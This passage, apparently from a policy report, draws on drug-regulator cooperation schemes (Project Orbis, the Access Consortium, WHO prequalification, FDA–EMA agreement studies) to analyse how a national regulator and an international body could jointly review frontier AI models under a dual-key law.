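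Canadian data give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Health Canada aims to complete a standard review in 300 days, a priority review in 180 and a conditional approval in 200. Lau and colleagues counted 117 approvals in 2022, 21 of them through Orbis. Twelve of those 21 had priority review, compared with 12 of the other 96. Another eight approvals were conditional, including some through Orbis. Depending on how many of the eight were Orbis approvals, these different targets alone would make the average Orbis review between 51 and 92 days shorter than the average for other drugs, even if the scheme saved no time. The 77-day saving that Skerritt and colleagues report for Canada falls within that range.

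This calculation uses target times instead of actual ones, covers a single year, and compares Orbis drugs with all other drugs, not just other cancer drugs. It shows that the choice of drugs could explain the whole difference, but Orbis may still have saved review time in Canada.

A similar doubt applies to the Swiss result. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* reports that Swissmedic shortened its approval times by more than 120 days between 2019 and 2021. It attributes this partly to international schemes such as Orbis and partly to unrelated measures, such as fewer rounds of label changes. If the applications outside Orbis were older on average, these unrelated measures would account for part of the 78.5-day difference.

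The reduction in the submission gap is harder to attribute to selection, because a company has to apply to the partner within about a month of applying to the FDA to get Type A treatment. Selection may still account for some of it, since a company with an important drug may want to launch it everywhere quickly. However, companies never submitted some drugs to the smaller regulators, which was one of the problems that led Pazdur to start the scheme. The statistics leave these drugs out, so the median may understate the true delay without Orbis.

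### EMA's version

EMA runs a similar scheme called OPEN. Other regulators assess a medicine in parallel with EMA, share information, and attend some of its meetings, including those of the committee that evaluates medicines. OPEN began with Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the WHO took part. In 2023 EMA extended it to drugs for resistant infections, promising drugs in its PRIME scheme, and medicines for other urgent needs. South Korea and Brazil have since joined. OPEN covers more diseases than Orbis, but Skerritt and colleagues found no statistics on whether it speeds up approvals.

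The FDA leads one scheme and the EMA leads the other, and neither is a full member of the other's. They hold regular calls about cancer drugs under review, which Pazdur says are meant to reveal why regulators differ, not to produce agreement. The FDA has also piloted a scheme for gene therapies, called CoGenT, in which the EMA and the regulators of Japan, Canada and Switzerland can attend meetings and discuss the FDA's reviews. Most of the timing evidence therefore comes from one very large agency working with smaller ones. A powerful national AI regulator and an international body might find it harder to agree on who should lead.

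### Applying to two AI reviewers on the same day

A dual-key law could require a developer to send both reviewers the same complete file on the same day. Neither would have to attend the other's meetings or read its analysis. The reviewers could add shared questions or joint meetings later if they wanted to cooperate more closely.

The saving would work differently than it does for medicines. Each new approval of a drug opens another market, so a faster Swiss review helps Swiss patients whatever the FDA does. Under a dual-key rule, the developer cannot release its model until the slower reviewer has finished. If the national review takes N days, the international review takes I days, and the developer applies to the international body g days late, the total wait is:

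T = max(N, g + I)

With N = 60, I = 80 and g = 100, the developer waits 180 days. If it applies to both regulators on the same day, it waits 80 days, a saving of 100. If the reviewers also share their analysis, and this shortens the international review by a quarter, about as much as in the Swiss study, the wait falls to 60 days, a further saving of 20. Applying simultaneously accounts for 100 of the 120 days saved, or 83%. Shortening the international review further would not reduce the wait, because the national regulator still needs 60 days.

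The gap matters more than any other number in this example, and 100 days may be too high, because a developer that needs both approvals already has a strong reason to apply for them at the same time. The rule would be most useful when someone wanted a delay. A developer might hope that an early national approval would put pressure on the international body. A government might insist on seeing the model first, as the White House reportedly did in the autumn of 2026, so the rule would need to bind governments as well as developers.

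The law would also have to prevent a developer from sending one reviewer a full file and the other an outline. The simplest solution is to start neither review until both reviewers confirm that the file is complete. After that, every answer to one reviewer's questions should go to the other on the same day, as in Orbis.

Regulators who review a file together also need a common schedule for accepting it in stages. Of the first 31 drug applications in the FDA's Real-Time Oncology Review, which accepts finished parts of an application early, 21 were also in Orbis. *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency* notes that taking part in both can make planning harder, because other countries may not be able to accept applications in the same way. If only one of two AI regulators accepted containment plans before a training run and test results during it, the other would start its review months later.

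Some features of Orbis would not work for a dual-key rule. The FDA chooses the drugs, partners can decline to take part, and the company can leave out a country. An AI law would have to specify which systems needed two approvals, so that neither the developer nor the lead agency could decide that a particular model needed only one. It would also need to set out what happens when a reviewer misses its deadline. If the reviewer were understaffed, counting a missed deadline as approval might let dangerous models through, while counting it as refusal would block safe ones.

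Staffing would also determine whether the reviews were simultaneous. Type C is common partly because small agencies cannot keep up with the FDA. An international body with too few testers might similarly wait for the national regulator's report and base its decision on it. This would delay the developer and make the second review less likely to catch the first reviewer's mistakes. The body would need enough staff to begin work on the first day, even if it reviewed only a few systems each year.

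One of the two would also have to organise the calls, pass on questions and keep track of the file. The FDA does this on top of its own full review, and its page lists five people, besides the centre's director, who manage Orbis applications or work with foreign regulators. Pazdur says that staffing is one of the main limits on the scheme and that adding countries takes time, because the agencies must assess one another's procedures and sign confidentiality agreements. Frontier AI would involve far fewer applications, but regulators would still have to complete most of these preparations before the first one arrived.

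The international body would probably be the better coordinator, because it could use the same staff and procedures for developers from every country. A national regulator would know its own companies better, but its government might press it to delay the file or limit what the other reviewer saw. The coordinator, whichever it is, should not be able to withhold documents or postpone the start of the other's review. If developers sent their files directly to both reviewers, the coordinator would have little opportunity to do either.

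## Relying on another reviewer's work

Two regulators that start a review on the same day can shorten a company's wait, but each still has to read the whole file. Regulators short of specialists often let another agency's work replace some of their own. Some agencies divide a file and check each other's reports, while others accept another agency's decision.

### Dividing one file: the Access Consortium

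The medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share review work through the Access Consortium. A company sends the same dossier to each partner whose approval it wants, changing only the country-specific module. Each regulator assesses Modules 1 and 2 (the forms, label and summaries) for itself. The partners divide up Modules 3 to 5 (the manufacturing data, animal studies and trials in people), so usually only one agency reviews a given part and writes a report and a draft list of questions. The other partners check its work, and together they send the company one combined list. Each regulator then makes its own decision on approval.

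Skerritt and colleagues report that the partners had approved 60 new drugs this way by the end of 2023. The table compares these drugs with others that the same regulators decided on between 2019 and 2023. The last two columns are calculated from medians, so they are approximate.

| Regulator | Days saved by applying earlier | Days saved in review | Sum | Share from applying earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
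| Australia | 374 | 27 | 401 | 93% |
| Canada | 272 | 5 | 277 | 98% |
| Singapore | 347 | 86 | 433 | 80% |
| Switzerland | 257 | 102 | 359 | 72% |

Companies sent these applications 68 to 93 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. As in Project Orbis, most of the time saved came from applying earlier. Dividing the work barely shortened Canada's reviews, perhaps because reviewers had to check each other's reports and agree on questions. The partners also found work-sharing too slow during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they exchanged information instead.

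The larger gain may be in staff time, although Skerritt and colleagues give no figures for it. They expect the first few joint reviews to take extra effort and only later ones to save work. In a 2022 survey, companies asked for predictable timetables and a single list of questions instead of a series of lists. Some regulators also want far more manufacturing data than others. Since all of them must receive the same dossier, one regulator's demands can make it larger for everyone, and some companies leave that country out or avoid the scheme altogether.

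Dividing an AI file between two reviewers would also save staff time. Suppose a full review takes 400 staff days (an invented figure). If each reviewer takes half the file and spends 50 days checking the other half, each spends 250 days and saves 150.

The drawback is that only one team examines each danger closely. Suppose again that each reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, so two independent reviews let through 1% of flaws. A second reviewer who only reads the first's report might catch three in ten of the flaws the first missed, and 7% would then get through. The reviewers could reasonably divide routine work, such as rerunning a standard test or checking that the logs are complete, but both should examine the developer's main argument that the model cannot cause serious harm.

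### An international reviewer: WHO prequalification

WHO's prequalification programme is the closest precedent in medicines for an international AI reviewer. WHO assesses a product's dossier, inspects the factories and, where necessary, has samples tested. It then adds acceptable products to a list that United Nations agencies and other large buyers use when buying medicines for poorer countries. The programme began with vaccines in 1987. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) reports that the list had more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025, and estimates that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for regulating medicines and vaccines.

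Prequalification does not allow a company to sell anything. It still needs approval from each country's regulator, which might otherwise repeat the whole assessment. In 2012 WHO began to pilot a collaborative registration procedure to prevent this. WHO (2016) sets out the steps:

1. A national regulator signs an agreement and names up to three officials who may see WHO's confidential reports.
2. The company sends that regulator the same technical file that WHO approved, and gives WHO written consent to share its findings with that country.
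3. The regulator accepts or declines the product for the procedure.
4. Within 30 days of the company's consent, WHO posts its assessment, inspection and laboratory reports on a restricted website.
5. The regulator decides within 90 calendar days, and normally within 60. The clock starts when it has both a complete application and the reports, and stops while the company answers questions.
6. Within another 30 days, the regulator tells WHO its decision and explains any departure from WHO's conclusion.

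WHO encourages regulators to check that the product is the same one WHO assessed and then concentrate on whatever depends on local use. For example, they may need to look at stability data, because a medicine can spoil faster in a hot climate. They may repeat any part of the assessment, and they can refuse a product that WHO has listed. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, both WHO and the national regulator in effect regulate products approved this way.

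By December 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the scheme's procedure for medicines and vaccines. Regulators approved 198 applications across all of WHO's collaborative routes that year, bringing the total to 1,712, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

One of those routes is for products that a strong regulator, such as EMA or Swissmedic, has already assessed. WHO passes that regulator's reports to the other regulators. The times below come from WHO (2017) for medicines, WHO (2026) for diagnostic tests, and *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) for the last row.

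| Route | Target | Median time achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines on WHO's list | 90 calendar days | 79 days, for 215 approvals in 2013–2017 |
| Diagnostic tests on WHO's list | 90 days | 71 days |
| Products that a strong national regulator has assessed | 90 working days | 76 to 131 working days, depending on the year, in 2021–2025 |

The medians in the first and last rows include the time companies took to reply, which the targets leave out, so regulators kept closer to their targets than the table suggests. The last route's 2025 median of 111 working days is about 155 calendar days, roughly twice the first route's 79 days for medicines on WHO's list. Roldão Santos attributes the difference to the last route handling more new drugs, while the others mostly handle generics. Frontier AI models are more like new drugs, so the longer times are probably the better guide.

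### Why reliance may not shorten the wait

A regulator that relies on another's review can approve a drug quickly and still finish later than one that does its own. In 2025 EMA assessed lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, through a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the EU. Zambia then approved it in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18, using EMA's reports. South Africa had taken the application in March, while EMA was still reviewing the drug, and did its own review. By Roldão Santos's dates, South Africa approved the drug at the end of October, a few days before Zambia, the fastest of the regulators that relied on EMA, did so on 4 November.

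Zambia saved a great deal of staff time but could not start until EMA had finished. The same would be true for AI. With a national review of 60 days and an international review of 80, as in the earlier example, the developer waits 80 days if both start together. If the international body instead waits for the national report and relies on it, its own review must take less than 20 days to save the developer time. Zambia's review took 12 working days, or about 16 calendar days, which would be just short enough. With a more typical reliance review, the developer would wait longer than with two full reviews run at the same time.

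Regulators can shorten the second step by letting officials from the relying countries join the first review. The EU procedure for medicines used abroad allows this, which may help explain the short times for lenacapavir. Officials who had joined the first review of an AI system would also know which questions the developer had struggled to answer.

Another weakness of the WHO scheme is that many countries depend on one institution's budget. After foreign aid cuts in 2025, WHO reorganised, and its regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff. An international AI body would have fewer products to review but would need scarcer and more expensive specialists. If it lost them, every country that relied on it would have to wait or approve models with less scrutiny.

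WHO could also attract applicants because large buyers, such as the Global Fund, want quality-assured products. Frontier AI has no equivalent buyers that could insist on an international review, so developers would need another reason to apply, which a dual-key law would provide.

### Accepting another regulator's decision

Recognition saves the most work but is rare among larger medicines regulators. Skerritt and colleagues name only Mexico, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. New Zealand planned to require approvals from two major regulators. The United Kingdom's fastest route, "Recognition A", has a 60-day review, so a drug could reach patients there soon after American or European approval.

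That route excludes several kinds of medicine. The right-hand column suggests the nearest equivalent in frontier AI.

| Excluded from the 60-day route | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| First-in-class active substances | A model with abilities that no approved model has had |
| Evidence from single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the drug, or from everyday medical use | A trial without a group that lacks the model, or records of how customers use it |
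| Drugs with only conditional approval elsewhere | A model with a temporary permit |
| Drugs whose environmental risk the first regulator did not assess | A model whose cross-border risks the national regulator did not assess |
| Cell and tissue therapies, and drugs for rare diseases | No close equivalent |

The exclusions cover many of the cases in which two competent regulators are most likely to disagree. A single-arm trial, for example, cannot show directly what would have happened without the drug, so each regulator has to judge this from other evidence. Because the exclusions keep out many of the drugs patients are waiting for, Skerritt and colleagues want Britain to narrow them. But a second opinion is most useful for those same drugs.

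A new frontier model would usually fall under the first row and often under the second. Recognition might still suit a minor update to a model that both reviewers had approved, if they had agreed in advance what counts as minor. They could not rely on the version number, since a model can become less safe even when the number changes only slightly, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Accepting another regulator's inspections

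The United States and the EU do not accept each other's drug approvals, but they have agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections. Inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as cleanliness, equipment and record-keeping. The United States has similar agreements with Britain and Switzerland.

An inspection shows only whether a particular factory met the rules when inspectors checked it. Two regulators can accept the result and still disagree about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, as the FDA and EMA have disagreed about early data on promising drugs. Agreeing on a factory is easier because both regulators apply similar written rules to things inspectors can see.

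IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a regulator whose law lets it accept another regulator's audit results, but not another regulator's review of a device's technical file. It starts by accepting audits and shortening its own technical reviews while it seeks a change in the law. Medical-device regulators also run a single audit programme in which one audit of a manufacturer can satisfy several countries. They decide together which auditing organisations qualify and assess them every year. The auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord face no comparable check.

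Reviewers of AI models could accept each other's findings on how a developer protects a model's weights, whether monitoring systems are running, and whether the model under test is the one in the file. One team could inspect a data centre and report against a shared checklist. The finding would need an expiry date, because a secure site can become insecure after a software update or a change of staff.

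A reviewer should accept another team's standard test score only for the exact settings that produced it, because rewording the instructions can shift a score, as the institutes' joint cyber tests showed. If both reviewers have agreed on the questions, instructions and number of attempts, a second team should get nearly the same score, and spot checks could confirm it. Each reviewer should judge for itself whether the testers tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability.

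### Proof that the product is the same

A reviewer can use another reviewer's report only if both are reviewing the same product. Under the WHO procedure, the two applications must have the same technical file, manufacturing process, specifications and essential product information, such as doses and warnings. The brand name and the language of the label may differ.

In WHO's route for products that a strong national regulator has assessed, the company also fills in a summary of the product's key quality information. That regulator confirms the summary is correct, and the other regulators compare it with the application they received. If a later change affects the summary, the first regulator has to confirm it again.

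These rules can exclude products that differ only slightly. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that a diagnostic test must keep the same name, product codes, component suppliers, labels and instructions to qualify. Countries have different rules on labels and instructions, so a manufacturer that follows them all may end up with versions that don't qualify as the same product.

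AI models create a similar problem because a developer might release the same weights in two countries with different safety filters. A finding about what the weights can do without any filters would apply to both versions, but a finding about how often the model refuses dangerous requests would apply only to the version the first reviewer tested. If the identity part of the common core lists the weights and filters separately, a second reviewer can see which findings still apply.

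Updates make it harder to rely on another reviewer's work. Once WHO accepts a change to a medicine, the company has up to 30 days to submit it to the national regulators. Each regulator then has 30 days from receiving WHO's findings to object. If it doesn't, WHO treats the change as accepted. That delay is usually acceptable for a drug, but a developer that changed its safety filters every month might leave the two reviewers permanently one version apart. Treating silence as consent would also be risky for a change that could weaken a safeguard. The developer should send such a change to both reviewers and wait for both to answer before releasing it to users.

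### Full reports instead of redacted ones

A redacted report may give the second regulator the first one's conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Skerritt and colleagues say regulators struggle to get unredacted reports from the FDA and can get few translated reports from Japan. As a result, EMA has become the main agency that others rely on. They suggest that when the same company applies in both countries, the FDA should redact only information that belongs to somebody else.

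WHO avoids much of the problem by getting the company's consent before sharing anything. But the company can consent only for its own information. If a supplier has kept part of its manufacturing process secret from the company, WHO needs the supplier's agreement as well. An AI developer might likewise be unable to consent for a cloud provider whose security systems appear in the report.

IMDRF advises regulators to look first at public information and to exchange only what they need for a decision. This limits leaks and may be enough for a familiar device. But a frontier model's published safety report would rarely be enough, because developers leave out details that could help an attacker. The second reviewer would need to know which attacks the first team tried, how long it spent on each, and which results it found hard to explain. This material could stay in a secure room, like the test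 logs.

### Judging the first reviewer

Regulators also need a way to decide whose reports to trust. They once looked for a "stringent regulatory authority". WHO's interim rules tied that label to membership, before 23 October 2015, of the ICH, the body behind the common drug dossier. A regulator outside that group could improve greatly without gaining the label.

WHO (2021) set out a replacement, the list of WHO-listed authorities. A regulator that wants to join must first reach at least the third of four maturity levels, meaning it has a stable and well-functioning system. It must also meet the fourth level's requirements for the work it wants to be listed for. WHO then evaluates how consistently the regulator performs, and an advisory committee recommends whether to list it. The first listing lasts five years. After renewal, WHO monitors the regulator continuously, and it can remove a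 regulator and publish its reasons.

By the end of 2025, WHO had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries. A listing can cover only some products or functions, so a regulator might qualify for its inspections but not for its reviews of clinical trials. WHO lets each user decide how far to rely on the list.

Listing by function would suit AI institutes because their skills vary, and one might qualify for hacking tests but not biology tests. Performance would be harder to judge, because most institutes are only a few years old and have never had to approve or refuse a model. An evaluator could instead give each institute test models with planted flaws and count how many it finds.

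Estimating an institute's miss rate precisely would take many planted flaws. If it missed 2 of 20, its measured miss rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. If it missed 10 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 5% to 18%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, so the miss rate in a real review could be higher.

Someone would also have to judge the international body. WHO both reviews products and judges national regulators. An AI body with both roles would have to grade the governments that fund it, and might hesitate to remove a powerful member's institute from its list. A separate panel could run the tests on both the institutes and the international body.

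### Which way reliance should run

WHO and national regulators rely on each other's work. When WHO reviews a vaccine, it uses the work of the regulator responsible for that vaccine, and it has a shorter process for medicines that a strong regulator has approved. GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations* summarises an analysis of about two dozen products by Duke University researchers with GHTC, a coalition that promotes new health technologies. In that analysis, the shorter process cut the average time for prequalification from 17 months to six.

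These reports can then be shared with other countries. WHO's 2016 procedure excluded products that WHO had listed based on another regulator's approval, because it did not have that regulator's reports to share. Under its *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025), WHO now shares the regulator's unredacted reports along with its own summary. Without the original reports, a third regulator would be relying on a summary of somebody else's review.

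For frontier AI, the case for the international body relying on the developer's national regulator is mostly practical. The national regulator would probably have more staff, stronger legal powers and access to classified information. But a government might have commercial or military reasons to want its own companies' models approved, and it might want to limit who else examines them, as in the access dispute of autumn 2026. If the international body relied on conclusions from such a government, its approval would add little.

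The national regulator could rely on the international body instead, as Zambia relied on EMA. Medicines regulation offers little precedent for a leading country doing this. Most participants in WHO's procedure are low- and middle-income countries, and the United States, the EU, Japan and China do not take part. A government with a leading AI industry is unlikely to hand the assessment of a military or economic asset to a new organisation. If it did, it would also lose the skills it needed to question that organisation's work. ICMRA, a coalition of medicines regulators, supports reliance in its *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* but warns that it should not replace building expertise.

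The developer's home regulator and the international body should each reach their own conclusion about the main dangers. They could still accept each other's inspections, identity checks and agreed test scores, and whichever reviewer is better placed could do that work.

Other countries have more reason to rely on the international body. Suppose a model needed approval from ten countries and the international body, and a full review took 400 days of staff time. Eleven full reviews would take 4,400 days. If only the home regulator and the international body did full reviews, and the other nine countries spent 40 days each on local questions, the total would be 1,160 days. The nine would have less protection against a mistake made in both full reviews, but many of them would not have enough specialists to do a full review themselves.

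WHO wants national regulators that rely on other regulators' reviews to put more effort into monitoring products already on the market. For AI, this could mean testing a model in local languages and investigating accidents. Regulators would need to share their findings with each other. If a country withdraws a medicine that it approved through WHO's procedure, it tells WHO why, and WHO warns the other participating countries that approved it. Under a similar rule for AI, a flaw that one small country found after release could lead the home regulator and the international body to reopen their reviews.

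## Keeping two judgments separate

Regulators that share files, draft questions and analysis keep the legal right to disagree. But a small agency could come to habitually follow whichever partner has more staff, much as foreign aviation authorities relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. One possible sign would be agencies agreeing more often after they begin to share their work.

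### How often regulators agree

Swissmedic compared its decisions on cancer drugs with the FDA's. For drugs with a new active substance, the two agencies made the same decision on 88% of applications in Project Orbis and 82% of those outside it, and Swiss reviews were faster in Orbis. When new uses of existing drugs are included, Swissmedic approved 77% of Orbis applications and 76% of the others, so working alongside the FDA does not seem to have made it more lenient. The agencies disagreed more often about new uses than about new substances, but Swissmedic does not give a percentage for new uses.

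These figures are based on very few cases. Only some of Swissmedic's 31 Orbis applications were for new substances. If there were 16, for example, 88% would mean 14 agreements, and one more disagreement would lower the rate to 81%. Swissmedic also compared decisions using cancer applications from 2009 to 2018, so changes at either agency over a decade could explain part of the difference.

The FDA and EMA have studied their own record on a larger scale. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) covers 107 applications on which both agencies reached an outcome between 2014 and 2016. It compares whether each agency approved the drug, what type of approval it gave, and for which patients, mostly using the agencies' published assessment reports. The agencies agreed on 91% of first decisions, and on 98% after companies had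 resubmitted their applications or asked for a re-examination.

Most of the early disagreements were about timing. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports eight drugs that EMA approved and the FDA at first declined. The FDA later approved all eight, usually after the company sent it data that EMA had already seen. With ixazomib, a drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma, it was EMA that declined first and approved later. Only two disagreements lasted. EMA approved corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease, and the FDA approved neither. (These eleven cases would make the first figure 90%, so Brennan or the study may have counted one of them differently.)

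Employees of the two agencies wrote the study, and it includes only drugs that reached a decision at both. Paquet notes in a legal summary that it also covers a short period and leaves out important kinds of biological medicine. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Approval by one agency alone may not reflect disagreement, because an agency cannot approve a drug if the company never applies. The National Academies' *FDA and EMA Collaboration* (2024) separates disagreements from missing applications for rare disease drugs. Both agencies approved 120 of these drugs between 2018 and 2022, and one agency alone approved another 39. In only eight of those 39 cases had the other agency rejected the drug or the company withdrawn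 its application. If all eight count as disagreements, the agencies agreed on about 94% of the 128 drugs.

Counting only approvals and refusals also misses many smaller differences. *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances* (Kühler, Bujar and colleagues, 2019) examined drugs that companies had submitted to both agencies within 91 days of each other. In 33 cases the company had asked both agencies to approve the same use, and the approved uses matched in 24 of them (73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 87%). In the other nine, both agencies approved the drug but disagreed about who should take it. They also differed in how firm an approval they gave. Of 25 cancer applications in the agencies' own study, the FDA gave 12 an accelerated approval, which depends on later confirmation, while EMA gave seven a comparable kind.

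The FDA and EMA disagreed mainly because they drew different conclusions from the same data about whether a drug worked. The next most common reason was that they had different data. EMA says it often saw extra trials or longer follow-up because companies had applied to the FDA first, and that it was then more likely to give a standard approval or approve a broader use. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, which covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, EMA's data ran a median of 136 days later than the FDA's. The difference in evidence can be greater for newer kinds of treatment. *Sponsors often submit different clinical evidence to FDA, EMA* (Craven, 2025) describes a study of cell and gene therapies in which companies usually sent both agencies the same trials, but only a handful of those trials had the same clinical evidence in both files.

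EMA and the FDA agreed less often, 62% of the time, on the requests for early support that Hanaizi and colleagues studied. In the 34 disagreements over identical data, EMA alone said no 23 times and the FDA alone 11 times, so neither was always stricter. Two regulators reviewing an AI model before training would have similarly early evidence, so they should expect to disagree more often than the 91% figure suggests.

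### Same trial, different verdict

Two competent agencies can read the same trial in opposite ways, as happened with glutamine, a treatment for sickle cell disease. The disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, known as crises. In the main trial, 230 people took either glutamine or a placebo for 48 weeks. Those on glutamine had a median of three crises, compared with four on the placebo, and went to hospital less often. The FDA approved the drug in 2017 based on this trial. As Brennan reports, EMA's committee concluded in 2019 that the trial had not shown that glutamine reduced either crises or hospital visits.

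The agencies differed over missing data. About 36% of the people taking glutamine left the trial early, compared with about 24% of those on the placebo, so the company had to estimate how many crises those who left would have had. EMA's committee did not accept the company's method. The groups differed by only one crisis, so a more pessimistic assumption about them could remove most of the benefit.

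A trial of whether an AI model helps novices with a dangerous biology task could run into the same problem. If more people gave up in the group without the model, the reviewers would have to decide whether to count them as failures, and that choice could determine whether the model appeared to help. Two reviewers with the raw results could each decide for themselves, but a reviewer with only the other's summary might never learn that the other had made this choice.

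The FDA and EMA disagreed about lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and later partly resolved the disagreement. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In an 18-month trial of 1,795 people, those on the drug declined 0.45 points less than those on a placebo, on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of the people on the drug and 1.7% of those on the placebo. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. A year later, EMA's committee recommended refusal because it judged that the small benefit did not outweigh the risk.

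The company asked for a re-examination, and in November 2024 the committee recommended approval for a narrower group that excluded people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that makes swelling more likely. Among the remaining patients, 8.9% of those on the drug had swelling. The European Commission approved lecanemab on those terms in April 2025. The FDA allows people with two copies to take it, with a prominent warning. A simple count of decisions would show a disagreement in 2024 and an agreement in 2025, although the agencies still differ about the patients at greatest risk. Neither position is plainly a mistake, since both depend on how much risk a patient should be allowed to accept for a modest delay in decline.

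### What an agreement rate can show

The higher agreement within Orbis has at least three possible explanations. Reviewers may have heard good arguments they would otherwise have missed, and Skerritt and colleagues think that access to the FDA's cancer specialists gives medium-sized agencies more confidence to decide early. The smaller agency may have deferred to the larger one. Or the drugs may have been easier to judge, since the FDA tends to choose those with impressive results. Cancer World's *Approval rating* reports that most disagreements over cancer drugs involve a narrow margin between benefit and harm.

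Regulators can also agree often without cooperating. According to the National Academies, between 2015 and 2020 the FDA approved 82–88% of applications for new drugs and EMA approved 78–89%, depending on whether the drug was for a rare disease. If each agency had approved applications at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 71–75% of them. Formal joint advice explains little of the agreement beyond that. Of the 42 drugs that both agencies accepted for early support, only one had received joint advice, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

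Agreement also does not show that the decision was right, because both agencies may make the same mistake. Later withdrawals offer a partial check. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe, Desai and colleagues, 2022) covers 89 cancer drugs that both the FDA and EMA had approved by the end of 2019. Three of the FDA's 31 accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal, compared with one of EMA's 23 conditional approvals. These numbers are too small to show which agency judged better.

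Suppose again that two reviewers each miss a serious flaw 10% of the time. Both miss it in 1% of cases if they are independent, 10% if the second always copies the first, and 5.5% if the second copies half the time. On flawed systems, independent reviewers would reach the same verdict 82% of the time, and copying half the time would raise this to 91%. The resemblance to the drug figures is a coincidence. Agreement would rise almost as much, to 90.5%, if both reviewers stayed independent and improved until each missed only 5% of flaws. Both would then miss a flaw in only 0.25% of cases. An outsider who saw agreement rise from 82% to about 91% could not tell whether undetected flaws had become more than five times as common or had fallen by three-quarters.

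### Safeguards and what they cost

Watching how each reviewer reaches its decision is more informative. The table lists five safeguards that would make this possible or keep the two judgments separate. Its times are rough estimates for an AI review that would otherwise take 80 days.

| Safeguard | Why it takes time | Extra days |
|---|---|---|
| Written preliminary views before any exchange | Reviewers cannot combine their work until both have written | 0–5 |
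| Different legal tests | The developer may answer a proposed refusal at a hearing | None for an approval, 10–15 for a refusal |
| Each reviewer's own questions | The developer needs time to reply | 5–10 |
| Some tests repeated by each reviewer | Both need access to the model | 0–10 |
| Separate published reasons, with dissent | Staff must write them before the decision | 3–5 |

If none of this work overlapped, an approval would take 8 to 30 days longer.

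**Preliminary views.** The FDA and EMA write down their opinions before they meet to discuss advice for a company. Two regulators reviewing an AI model could do the same on an agreed date, perhaps day 30. Each would record whether it accepted the main claims in the safety case, how confident it was, and what would change its mind. If one later adopted the other's position, its final report would have to explain why, which would help outsiders tell whether it had been persuaded or had deferred. Reviewers may become attached to a view once they have written it down, so managers should treat a well-explained change as good work. Before the agreed date, reviewers should withhold only their opinions from each other. A reviewer who finds that the developer's test environment is broken, or that someone could steal the model, should tell the other at once.

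American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA has generally taken this to mean two good trials, though it can accept one with supporting evidence. In Europe, EMA's committee gives an opinion and the European Commission makes the decision. Because the rules differ, an agency can't just adopt its partner's conclusion and must show that the evidence meets its own test. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an earlier Alzheimer's drug, under a rule that let it rely on the removal of amyloid as a likely sign of benefit. EMA's committee recommended refusal the same year because the two main trials had conflicting results and it did not think removing amyloid had been shown to help patients. The company withdrew its European application in 2022 and announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

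Separate legal procedures can be slow. Lythgoe and colleagues found that the Commission's step added a median of 62 days to European approval of cancer drugs. Swiss law gives the applicant a hearing before the final decision, which *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* describes as an unavoidable source of some delay. A dual-key law could limit hearings to proposed refusals, so they would not delay approvals. Different tests can also make more work for the developer. Verma and Arora (2026), in *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, warn that one gene therapy may need a different test of its strength for each region. Any differences between the regulators' tests for AI should therefore serve a purpose. For example, the national regulator might judge the risk to its own public, while the international body judged harm that could cross borders.

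In the Orbis review of Seagen's drug Tukysa, the company received some questions through the FDA and others directly from its partner agencies, according to Algorri and colleagues. The FDA–EMA study shows that a second set of questions can be valuable. The two agencies raised very similar scientific concerns, but EMA sometimes obtained data during its first review that the FDA received only when the company applied again. Skerritt and colleagues point out that agencies may settle an uncertainty faster by discussing it with each other than by asking the company. Regulators reviewing frontier AI could discuss their uncertainties in the same way, remove duplicate questions, and send the rest on shared dates, but no regulator should need another's permission to ask a question.

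Repeating every test would waste much of the time that a shared file saves. Each reviewer should repeat the few tests on which the main safety claim depends, and design at least one of its own. Rerunning the developer's test may reveal mistakes in how it was run, but not that the test was too easy. Automated tests may take only days and can run while other work continues, if the developer provides enough computers for both teams. A trial with hundreds of novices would take too long to repeat, so each reviewer should analyse the raw results itself instead. This analysis would have been enough to expose the dispute over glutamine.

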